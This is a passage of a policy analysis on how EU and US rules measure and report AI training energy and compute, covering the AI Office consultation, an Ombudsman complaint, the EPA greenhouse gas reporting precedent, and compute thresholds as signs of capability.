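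The public may not learn much from the answers. Participants filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and the AI Office plans to publish only a summary of the combined results. Readers will probably be unable to tell whether complaints about missing data came from small companies renting a few servers or from Google and Microsoft, which own their data centres.

Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission asked about inference as well as training, and about suitable measures of AI performance. A common method might therefore cover much more than the training figure in the Model Documentation Form. Including inference would fill the largest gap in the present documentation but make the method harder to finish. Inference energy depends on the length of each request and on how many requests a server handles at once, and a company other than the developer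 often runs the model. The Commission could issue a method for training first.

The AI Office also has a source of evidence that it lacked in 2024. Every developer that fills in the Form has to describe how it measured or estimated its training energy. The Office could request those descriptions from the largest developers and see where they differ. It would need only a few dozen documents, and would learn more about current practice from them than from an anonymous questionnaire.

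### The possible energy label

The consultation is also meant to help design an energy and emissions label for AI. The Commission has not decided to introduce one.

A label would need a common method even more than the confidential files do, because a customer comparing two labels cannot ask the developers for their chip-hours and recalculate the figures, as an official can. The Commission would also have to choose a unit, because total training energy is a poor guide to which model uses less electricity for a given task.

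A public energy label would also need a legal basis for publishing the figures. The AI Act requires authorities to keep developers' documentation confidential, so the AI Office could not copy energy figures from it onto a label unless developers agreed or the EU passed a new rule.

The Commission has moved faster on data centres. In April, Jones (2026) reported in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* that the Commission was consulting on both AI energy measurement and the data-centre rating scheme. By 21 September it had adopted the scheme in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026).

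The comparison is a little unfair because the data-centre consultation concerned a draft regulation and the AI one concerned a study. Officials working on the ratings could also draw on an established standard for PUE and two rounds of reports. But the EU required those reports before it had decided how to rate data centres. Many of the early entries were wrong, and the Commission did not treat that as a reason to wait.

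### How soon a method could apply

As of early December 2026, no delegated act under Article 53(5), or draft of one, appears to be public. Once the Commission adopts an act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An act adopted in January 2027 would take effect in April at the earliest, 20 months after the documentation duty began.

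The Commission would then have to decide what happens to the figures already on file. Developers could recalculate them only if they had kept the underlying records, such as chip-hours and server readings. A developer with those records could apply almost any new method in an afternoon, while one that saved only a total in MWh might have to guess. Asking developers to keep these records now would reduce the problems caused by the delay, whatever method the Commission eventually picks.

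The delay may also discourage investment in better measurement. The Green Software Foundation, which wants companies to adopt its own method, concedes that some may reasonably prefer to wait for the official one.

### An existing method that falls short

The foundation's method, Software Carbon Intensity for AI, shows how far a ready-made standard would get the Commission. It extends a general standard for software that the International Organization for Standardization approved in March 2024. The formula is:

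**score = (energy used × grid emissions per unit of energy + a share of the emissions from making the hardware) ÷ units of output**

The energy term covers all the hardware reserved for the work, including idle chips. The boundary for developers runs from data collection through training to testing, which would produce a much larger number than the final training run alone.

The method is less helpful for comparing models, because developers can choose whether to divide by FLOP, training tokens or parameters. Suppose one developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and another trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the parameter-based formula, both models need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training them also causes the same emissions, they get the same score per FLOP, but the smaller model looks twice as good per token and twice as bad per parameter.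 Each developer could publish whichever score it preferred.

The Green Software Foundation also acknowledges that data on emissions from making the hardware are often unavailable and that nobody has to verify the scores. It accepts that a plain energy figure in MWh is simpler for a regulator to check and means the same in every country.

For Article 53(5), the Commission could adopt only this method's way of counting energy. It would still have to decide what the total should cover. A study can measure how much the total changes when experiments are included, but whether to include them depends on what the EU wants the figure to represent.

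### What developers can report meanwhile

Without a common method, a developer can use any reasonable approach and describe it. It could honestly report the hypothetical run from earlier sections as 3,500, 5,000 or 6,400 MWh, depending on whether it used the chips' rated power, server meters or the servers' rated power.

The lack of a common method matters less to the AI Office, because an official who knows the chip-hours, server type and PUE can recalculate all three entries on the same basis. Anyone without those inputs would wrongly conclude that one model had used almost twice as much energy as another.

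The Form's "N/A" option, for developers whose suppliers withhold critical information, became the subject of a formal complaint.

### Lagodinsky's complaint

Soon after the AI Office published the Code, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act through the legislative process, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen to object to the exemption. In the letter, dated 29 July 2025, he called it a last-minute loophole that defied the legal text and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission accepted the Code without removing the exemption.

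In October, an EU lawmaker complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violates the binding text of the AI Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

The wording of the Act supports him. Lawmakers foresaw that data would be missing, so Annex XI lets developers estimate their energy use from their computational resources. The Code adds another allowance that the Act does not mention.

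The best defence of the Code is that a developer with no inputs cannot estimate its energy use. A company could be in that position if it trained a model through a cloud service that charged by the token and never disclosed which chips it used. But a developer that rents chips by the hour knows enough to make an estimate. If it knew only that it had used H100s for 4.17 million chip-hours, it could combine the lowest and highest plausible values for power and PUE to get a range of about 3,200 to 8,400 MWh. That range is wide, but it is still an estimate, which is all Annex XI requires.

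Lagodinsky's claim that the duty becomes unenforceable is slightly overstated. The Code is voluntary and cannot change the Act, so the Commission could still ask a developer for an estimate. But it would have trouble justifying a fine for leaving the field empty when it had accepted a Code that allows developers to do so.

### The Commission's reply and the inquiry

According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told Lagodinsky that its role was to decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not to amend it. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission give the Code general validity through an implementing act, a binding measure.

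The reply is partly convincing. Outside experts drafted the Code after consulting companies and campaigners, and companies might not have signed it if the Commission could rewrite it afterwards. Rejecting the Code over one field would also have meant losing its chapters on copyright and safety. But the Commission could hardly judge whether the Code covered developers' duties without checking each duty. It could have accepted the Code and stated publicly that it still expected an energy estimate from every developer.

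Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). She asked the Commission to:

- respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting
- clarify why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code
- explain how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act

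She also asked for a first meeting by 20 March. While the inquiry was still open, the July 2026 amendments removed the power to approve a code in this way, which made the last question largely irrelevant.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 8 October 2026. Her office announced that she had encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data. The announcement's title does not show whether she agreed that the exemption breaks the law. Even if she did, her conclusions do not bind the Commission, and only the EU's courts could give a binding interpretation of Annex XI.

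The Commission can still close the loophole through the delegated act it has put off, which would bind every developer, whether or not it had signed the Code. The act could specify default values for missing data, such as the full rated power of the servers and the world-average PUE of 1.58. For the hypothetical run, these defaults would give about 8,400 MWh instead of the true 5,000. A developer that didn't want the higher number on file would have a reason to press its cloud company for real readings, and a stronger one if the number also appeared on a public label.

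## Whether unsettled measurement methods justify waiting

Almost everyone who studies AI's energy use agrees that the methods for measuring it are unsettled, but they disagree about whether governments should wait for better methods before requiring reports. The debate is more about energy than compute, because the European Commission has already told EU developers how to count FLOP.

The strongest case for waiting has five premises:

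1. There is no agreed method. Bashir and colleagues, the Amazon researchers, write that there is no consensus on what counts as training emissions.
2. Nobody can compare figures that developers produce by different methods. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that estimates for the same model can differ substantially for this reason.
3. Such figures mislead policymakers, or punish developers for being candid. Castro (2024), in *Rethinking Concerns About AI’s Energy Use*, a report for a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, collects examples of misleading figures.
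4. An early rule would fix a poor method in place and burden small companies. Bashir and colleagues think the evidence is too thin to mandate a single method. DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association, has called minimum standards for data centres premature.
5. Waiting costs little. Castro expected high costs and better efficiency to limit AI's energy use, which would leave time to get the method right.

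More people accept the premises of the argument for waiting than accept its conclusion. Castro wants transparency standards and voluntary commitments from developers, Bashir and colleagues want developers to start measuring now, and Bahi and colleagues want mandatory disclosure. Some companies may have made the whole argument in the EU's 2026 consultation, but they answered anonymously.

### Choices that research cannot settle

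The unsettled questions are mostly about what to count. More data from companies would not settle some of the questions that Bashir and colleagues leave until last, such as how to divide a shared cluster's power among its users, because people disagree about which method is correct.

Delay helps if someone is gathering evidence that will settle how to measure training compute and energy use. But whether to count failed runs in a model's total is a choice about what the figure is for, and a government could make that choice now, which considerably weakens the case for waiting.

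Computer hardware offers a precedent. Analysts conventionally spread the emissions from making a server over its expected life. Bashir and colleagues note that people settled on workable conventions like this one even though the products varied a great deal. They doubt that AI developers will reach a full consensus soon, or perhaps ever.

Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts*, also concede that scientists have no consensus on how to measure the environmental effects of AI data centres. They still want governments to make operators report, because voluntary reporting has not produced the necessary data. Strubell co-wrote the 2019 estimate that turned out to be 88 times too high, which was made without the developer's records.

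### How rough a figure can be

A developer's own figure can be quite inaccurate and still improve on outsiders' estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* describes a test in which Vanderbilt University scholars Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan entered the same inputs into four online calculators to estimate the energy a task would use. For one model, the highest estimate was 58 times the lowest.

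Published figures for the energy used by a chatbot request also vary widely. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper in favour of mandatory reporting by data centres, gives a range of 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

Suppose instead that a developer's reported figure is within 50% of the true value. If the true value is 1 watt-hour, the figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 watt-hours.

| Source of the figure | Highest value divided by lowest |
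|---|---|
| Four calculators, same model and inputs | 58 |
| Published figures for a chatbot request | 12.5 |
| A developer's report, within 50% either way | 3 |

The comparison makes reporting look slightly better than it should. The figures in the middle row describe different models and requests, and the lowest came from Google itself, so not all of the 12.5 is error. The calculators are a fairer test because they all estimated the same thing.

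How accurate reports need to be depends on how much energy use differs between models. Bashir and colleagues put the energy for final training runs at anywhere from under 500 MWh to over 200,000 MWh, a more than 400-fold range. If two developers both report within 50% of the truth and one figure is more than three times the other, the runs must have used different amounts of energy. An official could therefore be confident that a run reported at 50,000 MWh used more than one reported at 5,000 MWh, but could not tell whether a run reported at 5,000 MWh used less than one reported at 8,000 MWh.

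The advantage disappears when developers count different things. Suppose two developers have identical projects that each use 125,000 MWh, of which the final run uses 5,000 MWh, or 4%, the same share as in Moshi's emissions. If one reports only the final run and the other reports the whole project, their figures differ by a factor of 25 even when both are perfectly accurate. If each figure can also be off by 50% in either direction, they could differ by a factor of 75, which is worse than the calculators.

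A short description of the method prevents most mistaken comparisons between developers' figures. An official who reads "final run only, server meters, error up to 20%" knows what to compare the number with. If another developer can't separate its final run from its experiments, the official at least knows that the two figures can't be compared.

Errors also matter less when every developer makes the same one. If all developers multiplied their chip-hours by the chips' rated power, their totals would all be too low by a roughly similar proportion. A run that used twice as much electricity as another would still appear to have used about twice as much. The industry total would be wrong, but a single correction would fix most of the error. This is one reason to agree with Bashir and colleagues that "imperfect but consistent measurement" now is better than waiting for a consensus. Their employer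 already offers a tool for such reports, so it stands to gain from modest rules that start soon.

### A history of overestimates

Castro's best evidence is that people have been badly wrong about the energy use of digital technology before. During the dot-com boom of the 1990s, a Forbes article predicted that the digital economy would use half of the electric grid's output within a decade. By the time Castro wrote, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and data networks about the same.

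In 2019 a French think tank said that watching Netflix for half an hour caused the same emissions as driving almost four miles. Castro puts the distance at 10 to 100 yards, which makes the claim 70 to 700 times too high. Several news outlets repeated the claim before the think tank corrected it a year later.

In AI, too, the 2019 estimate for Google's architecture search made headlines, but the correction did not. In October 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the White House about the environmental impact of a planned national computing resource for AI research. Castro says such groups were relying on the mistaken study.

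These cases show that bad numbers spread easily and are hard to withdraw. It is less clear how much harm they did, since a campaign group's letter is less consequential than a bad law. The cases also don't support waiting, because none of the numbers came from mandatory reports; outsiders produced them without the companies' records. In the AI case, the error was revealed when the people who had run the search published what they knew. Castro seems to recognize this, since his report's first recommendation is to develop energy transparency standards for AI models.

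His list also contains only overestimates, which would give a legislator a distorted view of the problem. Companies' own figures can be too low. Lenoir and Parker (2025), in *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack*, cite an estimate that emissions reports based on green energy purchases come out six times lower than reports based on the electricity a data centre actually uses.

The worry that candid developers will look worse than their rivals is stronger. Suppose one company publishes the energy used for a whole project, 12,500 MWh, while its rival publishes only the 5,000 MWh used for a final training run. The more open company looks two and a half times as wasteful, and its managers may decide to publish less next time. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators of AI data centres, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Critics therefore had a figure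 to use against Google but not against the other 12 operators.

But this problem comes from voluntary publication, and requiring all companies to report the same thing would reduce it. Confidential reports would mostly avoid it, because an official could ask both developers what they counted before drawing conclusions.

### The greenhouse gas precedent

The United States has already tried mandatory reporting with methods of uneven quality. In a spending law for 2008, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make large emitters in all sectors report their greenhouse gas emissions. EPA published the rule in October 2009. It generally covers sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and about 8,200 facilities and suppliers now report.

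EPA required sites to report their emissions before all of them could measure precisely. Its rule has four methods for calculating emissions from burning fuel, and EPA generally expects operators of larger equipment to use better ones. A similar tiered system would be possible for training energy, though nobody has adopted one.

| Precision | Burning fuel under the US programme | A possible scale for training energy |
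|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Fuel records and standard emission factors | Chip-hours, a standard power figure and PUE |
| Higher | Measured heat content of the fuel | Chip-hours, power measured on a sample of servers, and PUE |
| Higher still | Measured carbon content of the fuel | Meter readings from all the servers, and PUE |
| Highest | A continuous monitor in the chimney | Meter readings from the servers and the cooling equipment |

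In early 2010, EPA let facilities without the required instruments use the best monitoring methods available to them while they installed the equipment. Facilities certify their own reports and are not required to hire outside auditors. Software flags implausible entries, and EPA staff ask facilities about them. A regulator could check reported training energy in the same way, by comparing it with chip-hours.

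#### Whether the first method stuck

The programme is a good test of whether an early rule fixes a poor method in place. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) lists 30 further rules related to the programme between July 2010 and April 2024, 17 of them before the end of 2011. Some added new industries, while others changed the methods, as in 2016, when EPA revised monitoring methods and emission factors.

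Oil and gas companies' methane reports offer some support for waiting. In 2022, Congress decided to charge these companies for methane emissions above certain limits, based on the emissions they reported. It also ordered EPA to make sure the reported figures were based on empirical data. In May 2024, EPA responded with new and improved calculation methods and tried to close possible gaps in what companies reported. The sector had by then been reporting for more than a decade, and EPA could have overhauled the methods earlier, but it did so only after Congress ordered it to act.

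Rough methods were acceptable, though, while the reports only provided information. Congress asked for better ones when companies were going to pay according to the results. Reports of training energy still only provide information, so a government can tolerate much larger errors in them than it could if developers paid by the megawatt-hour.

Revising a measurement method can make this year's figures impossible to compare with last year's unless companies have kept the underlying records.

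#### What reporting costs

EPA estimated that the greenhouse gas programme costs companies $303 million a year, a figure it called conservative. That averages about $37,000 for each of the 8,200 that report.

A reporting cost of $37,000 would be a serious burden on a small AI developer. By the estimate cited earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. At the same price per operation, a model just above the Commission's 10²³ FLOP guide would cost about $70,000 to train, and reporting would add more than half to that cost. For a model at 10²⁵ FLOP, reporting would add about 0.5%.

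The real cost for AI developers is probably far lower. Many of EPA's reporters have to sample fuels or survey equipment for leaks, while a developer mostly has to copy figures from its logs and its cloud bill. The Energy Information Administration expects its proposed survey to cost each data centre about $830. At that price, reporting would add just over 1% to the cost of the $70,000 model. A government still worried about small companies could set a threshold, as EPA did, or let them use the simplest method, without delaying the rule for everyone else.

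#### The attempt to end the programme

In September 2025 EPA proposed to drop 46 of the 47 categories of emitters and suppliers from the programme, and to suspend most reporting by the remaining one, oil and gas, until 2034. It gave legal authority and cost as its main reasons. The Clean Air Act lets EPA collect information for certain purposes, and the agency now thinks most of these reports serve none of them. It says it has used little of the information since 2011 to carry out other parts of the Act.

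EPA's case for repeal does not depend on measurement uncertainty, although the agency suggests that other public bodies could find "potentially more accurate methods" of getting the data. The programme collected reports for about 15 years using a mixture of methods. According to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026), EPA used those reports to compile the world's most complete inventory of greenhouse gas emissions.

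The proposal does point to a weakness that AI reporting could share. A government that collects figures without a clear use for them will struggle to defend the cost later. There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet asked any developer for its energy figures. If that continues for years, companies could fairly complain that they are preparing figures nobody reads.

The programme also shows how a short delay can grow. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for this extension, according to its article *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. In October, EPA's *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026) announced a second extension. The reports are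 now due more than 11 months after the original deadline, and EPA is still considering comments on its proposal.

Companies can dislike a particular measurement method and still find it useful to have an official one. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes an oil and gas industry that was trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal system it relies on.

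### What a delay would cost

The costs of waiting are of two kinds, lost records and poorer planning, and they apply to different rules.

Lost records matter most for reports on individual models. Nobody can meter a training run after it has finished. The developer may have deleted the logs or replaced the chips, and the engineers who knew what happened may have left. Repeating the run to measure it would cost millions.

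In the hypothetical run from earlier sections, a developer that kept its chip-hours but had no data on power or PUE could narrow its energy use to between about 3,200 and 8,400 MWh. If it had also lost the chip-hours and knew only that training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100 chips, utilisation could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the range would widen to roughly 2,200 to 17,000 MWh. The highest value would then be almost eight times the lowest, instead of less than three times. This overstates the difference somewhat, since chips draw less power when they are waiting, but losing the single log entry for chip-hours would still add more uncertainty than most of the disputes about method.

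Without reports, standards bodies also lack the evidence they need. Bashir and colleagues say that a developer's whole project takes two to three times as many chip-hours as its final run if the design is familiar, and up to 25 times as many if it is new. They illustrate this range with only three projects, BLOOM, OLMo and Moshi. Figures from thirty developers would show whether the ratio is predictable enough for a standard to use a default value. Anyone who thinks the evidence is too limited for a rule should therefore want more developers to report. Developers would have to report the final run separately from the rest of the project, because totals alone wouldn't help much.

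Missing data on whole sites leads to poor planning. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert about data centres at its highest level. The first thing it urged grid companies to do was collect detailed information about these customers. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which a voltage disturbance made 60 data centres switch to their own generators at once. Grid operators then had to cut power generation quickly to avoid wider outages.

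An annual figure for one model's training energy would not have helped grid operators. Maksimov explains that the power drawn by a training run can jump or fall in less than a second, so operators need detailed data about how each site behaves. The grid problem is urgent, which is a strong reason to require reports from data centres soon but a weak reason to require them from model developers.

Castro was too relaxed about the grid. He expected the costs of chips and electricity to limit AI's growth, and better hardware to keep its energy use in check. Maksimov cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. The top of that range is almost twice the bottom, and the two would require quite different power plants. Kneese and Strubell warn that bad forecasts can lead utilities to build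 things nobody uses. They point to Microsoft, which paused data-centre projects in Wisconsin and Ohio.

Maksimov compares the situation to the oil crisis of 1973. When Arab producers cut off supplies, the US government depended on figures that oil companies volunteered. Witnesses told Congress that nobody could say how bad the shortage was, and some citizens suspected that there was none. Congress then gave federal agencies the power to collect energy data. Officials could ask for the oil companies' books afterwards, but AI developers might not have equivalent records unless a rule requires them.

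### Accuracy as a reason to stall

Some critics suspect that demands for better measurement are a tactic. Lenoir and Parker write that how accurate a figure needs to be depends on its use, so someone can always argue that it is not accurate enough. People who would lose from a decision can exploit this by asking for a more precise model first. Lenoir and Parker compare this to the tobacco industry stirring up controversy about the harm its products did, and to fossil fuel companies spreading misleading science to delay action on climate change.

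Lenoir and Parker take this charge from earlier research on other industries, not from their own interviews with nine experts on AI's footprint. They give no example of an AI company that delayed an energy rule by asking for more accuracy. The comparison with tobacco also goes too far if it implies that the doubts are invented. Independent researchers share the industry's doubts about AI energy figures, and the 2019 error was real.

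A company's motives don't show whether its argument is right. It is more useful to ask anyone who wants a delay how accurate a method would have to be, what work would get it there, and whether developers should keep records in the meantime. Bashir and colleagues answer these questions well, since they set out what developers can report now and what has to come later. Castro at least asks for standards. A company that wanted a delay and also opposed record-keeping would be hard to take seriously, because the method can't improve without records.

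### Ways to start before the method is settled

A government can require developers to report some information now and the rest once measurement methods improve. Several designs do this, and they differ mainly in what they require first.

| Design | First step | Later steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records first | Developers keep chip-hours, meter readings and a note of what they counted | Confidential reports, then publication | Officials may never ask for the records |
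| Carnegie Mellon | Standard metrics and six months of voluntary reporting | A gradual move to mandatory reporting | No date for the mandatory stage |
| Bashir and colleagues | Developers report the final run | Experiments, then the questions that need agreement | Nobody has to take part |
| Castro | Standards and voluntary commitments | None | Developers with poor figures can decline |

In the second design, proposed by Krishnan, Jhaveri and Palat at Carnegie Mellon University, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead work on metrics for training, inference, data centres and hardware. The Department of Energy and EPA would then run the voluntary programme and move gradually towards a mandatory one. The data would go straight into national energy forecasts and grid planning, so the reports would have a definite use from the start.

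A trial period would reveal badly worded questions before anyone faced a penalty for answering them wrongly. The number of implausible entries in the European data-centre database in its first year suggests that it needed one. But six months is short for reporting training energy, because a large run usually takes two to six months and some developers would not start and finish one in that time. They could report on an earlier run if they had kept the records, so the voluntary trial would work better after a period of compulsory record-keeping.

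The companies that volunteered would probably also be the ones with good meters and low figures. Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan are more hopeful. According to The Regulatory Review, they think energy use varies so much between models that efficient developers may publish their figures to attract customers. That could well happen, but the government would still know little about the inefficient ones. EPA is also an awkward choice to run a new reporting programme while it is trying to close most of its existing one.

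Starting with record-keeping costs the least and prevents the only irreversible loss, that of data nobody saved. It also requires very little agreement about method. According to Digital Watch, the European Commission has said that a full picture of AI's energy use needs data on computational resources, electricity and hardware. Developers can save all of this data without knowing how a future formula will combine it. EU rules already do part of this, but they require only the energy figure, not the readings behind it.

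Confidential reports could follow within a year or so. At that stage a regulator needs a total, a description of the method and an error range, and can ask about anything that looks odd. A fixed start date would help, because a stage set to begin "when the method is ready" may never begin.

Doubts about measurement matter most when the figures are published. Customers who see 5,000 MWh beside one model and 8,000 MWh beside another will assume that the first took less energy to train, even if both figures could be wrong by half. A government could publish broad bands first, such as under 1,000 MWh, 1,000 to 10,000 MWh and over 10,000 MWh. Some models near the edges would be placed in the wrong band, but readers would be less likely to draw conclusions from small differences. Exact rankings and labels should wait until developers count the same things and measurement errors are smaller than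 the differences between models.

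## Whether doubt about what the figures show justifies waiting

A regulator might learn little even from perfectly accurate figures. Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and training energy has only ever been a partial guide to a model's environmental effects. Someone who wants to delay reporting can accept that developers know how to measure both and still ask why governments should collect the figures.

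Better meters would not remove doubt about what the figures show. For compute, though, that doubt is a much stronger argument against strict duties that depend on the figure than against collecting it.

### Why compute is a weaker sign of capability

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan added that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum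 LessWrong.

California, New York and South Korea all set their thresholds at 10²⁶. California's law would still cover Anthropic if just one of its models had exceeded the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the discussion, guesses that the strongest ones did. But the law requires a report on release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a leading model below it without being legally required to publish one.

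The statement does much less to undermine the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. Kaplan gave an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, so a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold, would still fit his description.

Reinforcement learning is one reason that models of similar size can differ so much. Developers track the first stage of training with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic also scores finished models on an internal index that combines many capability tests. The scores below come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

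| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | About the same as o3 | 127 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, and the test settings varied, so small gaps mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to explain by these differences, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

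This is good evidence against judging a model by its pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against judging it by cumulative training compute, because the EU's total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with a cumulative measure, because it was a larger model with a better pretraining loss and still scored 12 points below o3. OpenAI has not published the total compute for either model, so outsiders can't tell whether o3 reached the higher score with less.

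Reasoning at inference time further weakens the link between training compute and performance, because a developer can improve a model's answers after training has finished. The hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. With 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, the answer takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and the model may solve problems it would otherwise fail. Its reported training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases.

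Capability has grown faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the group's own index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. The timing alone doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but it is consistent with the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

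Synthetic data and distillation also let a developer benefit from compute that does not appear in its own total. A small model can learn from the outputs of a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the European Commission does not require the small model's developer to count that compute. Two models with the same reported compute can therefore differ greatly in ability because one learned from a better model.

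### What a sixfold yearly gain would do to a threshold

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. In other words, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the compute. If that rate continues, the compute needed after a number of years is:

**compute needed later = compute needed today ÷ 6^years**

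If the compute needed for a capability fell 36-fold in two years, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 2.8 × 10²⁴. That is well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than half the compute of the hypothetical run used in earlier sections. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until the capability takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
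|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 12 months |

The sixfold estimate could be wrong in either direction. Errors in public compute figures lead to errors in any efficiency gains calculated from them. If recent models took less compute than outsiders believed, as Kaplan says Anthropic's did, then efficiency has improved faster than such a calculation shows. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they took less than 10²⁶, his guess was at least three times the true figure.

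On the other hand, some improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, where a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A company doing a smaller run would then get less of the gain. The difference is probably smaller in the two-year calculation, where the run shrinks by a factor of 36 rather than 100,000. Smaller companies may also not know the methods, because the leading developers keep many of them secret.

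Compute still matters, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The largest developers can use these better algorithms in their biggest runs too, so among models trained at about the same time, those trained with the most compute are still likely to be among the strongest. Compute is a much less reliable guide to the relative strength of models trained two years apart.

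### Why a weak indicator may be worth collecting

Compute still has the advantage of being known before there is a model to test, which matters because a serious incident may happen during training or internal use. Even a rough early figure gives a regulator time to decide which developers to question.

A government can also revise a threshold, although deciding whether to raise or lower it is harder. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure when developments such as better algorithms make this necessary for it to reflect the state of the art.

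If the aim is to find every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. With algorithms becoming six times as efficient each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took slightly more than that, so the rule would cover a very large number of ordinary models. If the aim is to find the most advanced models of the day, the threshold can stay where it is or rise as leading developers use more compute. The Act's reference to the state of the art suggests that this is its aim, but the risks it lists depend on what a model can do, whether or not a stronger one exists.

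Revision can also be slow. California's legislature removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The California Department of Technology invites comments on the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, so the state may still change them. If a legislature updated its threshold every two years, the threshold could be off by a factor of 36 just before each update.

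The best reply is that a figure can be too weak a sign of danger to justify strict duties and still be worth collecting. If developers released 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and eight of those ten were among the 40 that took the most compute, a regulator could find most of the dangerous models by examining those 40 first. Imposing expensive safety duties on all 40 would burden the developers of 32 harmless models and miss two dangerous ones. If only five of the ten were in the top 40, compute would be a poor basis for the duties, but examining those 40 would still find five dangerous models, while examining 40 chosen at random would find two on average.

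Researchers also need compute figures to find out how fast the link is weakening. Kaplan's statement is persuasive because he disclosed something about compute that only Anthropic knew. An official who had the compute figures and test scores for thirty models could measure the change directly and see whether it differs between large and small developers.

### Waiting, changing the metric or reporting more

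#### The case for delay

Regulators have little time, and a bad indicator can waste it. Officials checking whether a model took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train have less time to test whether it can break into a computer network. They may also treat a model as safe because it falls below a compute threshold. Once that threshold is in law, companies have a reason to design around it, for example by moving compute from training to inference.

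GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks.

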